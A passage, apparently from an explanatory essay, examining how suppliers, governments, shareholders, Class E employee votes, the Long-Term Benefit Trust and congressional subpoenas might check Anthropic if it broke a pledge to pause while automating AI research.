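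This argument probably exaggerates how independent a winner would be. Even a company with superhuman AI researchers would need chips, electricity and permission to operate. The Register notes that Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies that also compete with it (reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*). Those suppliers might refuse to support a developer they thought was endangering them, but they might also refuse merely to help their own models. A government could cut off a company's power or take control of its data centers. The Pentagon has already threatened Anthropic with losses much larger than a $1 million fine, but it did so to make the company loosen its limits.

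### Shareholders and employee votes

Public shareholders could make the trust cost *U* easier to see. When a listed company breaks a pledge, anyone can look up how its share price moved that day, as Karpoff and his co-authors did for companies that polluted or committed fraud. Anthropic's executives would also have to disclose important changes in their business regularly, under laws that punish misleading statements. But people who buy shares in a company that plans to automate AI research may object more to a pause than to a broken promise, in which case the share price would rise when the company broke its pledge.

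Ordinary shareholders could not outvote the seven co-founders, who will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to the November 17 filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can sell, and a large enough sale would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock, but a company with $131 billion in hand could ignore that pressure for some time.

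Employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of shares, Class E, which carry votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the founders need the employees' votes to do so, employees could protect the Trust by withholding them. This would be a formal power that employees could use without giving up their jobs. OpenAI's employees lacked such a power in 2023 and could only threaten to leave.

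The staff could use their votes only if the Trust opposed something the founders wanted and the founders then tried to override it, so the votes don't give staff the power to stop a training run. Employees might also side with the founders, as OpenAI's did with Altman against a board that was supposed to protect the mission. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would provoke such a conflict over safety, since he thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. If automation reduced the workforce to a small group close to the founders, the votes would be even less of a check.

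### Public alarm

The Future of Life Institute's statement and the polls from the fall show that the public might react strongly if a company automated its research while breaking a promise to stop. Public anger could affect customers and recruits, but it could have its greatest effect by changing what officials do. Congress could force Anthropic to release evidence it kept out of METR's report. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

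A subpoena would let lawmakers judge the acceleration without depending on what Anthropic chose to publish. They could also subpoena the same evidence from other developers, which would matter if Anthropic is right that its rivals are close behind. The Trump administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Chan and Huamani noted, so the pressure would probably have to come from Congress or the states. It would also have to come quickly, because METR saw nothing likely to prevent further acceleration within a year. Congress had left the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in committee for more than a year.
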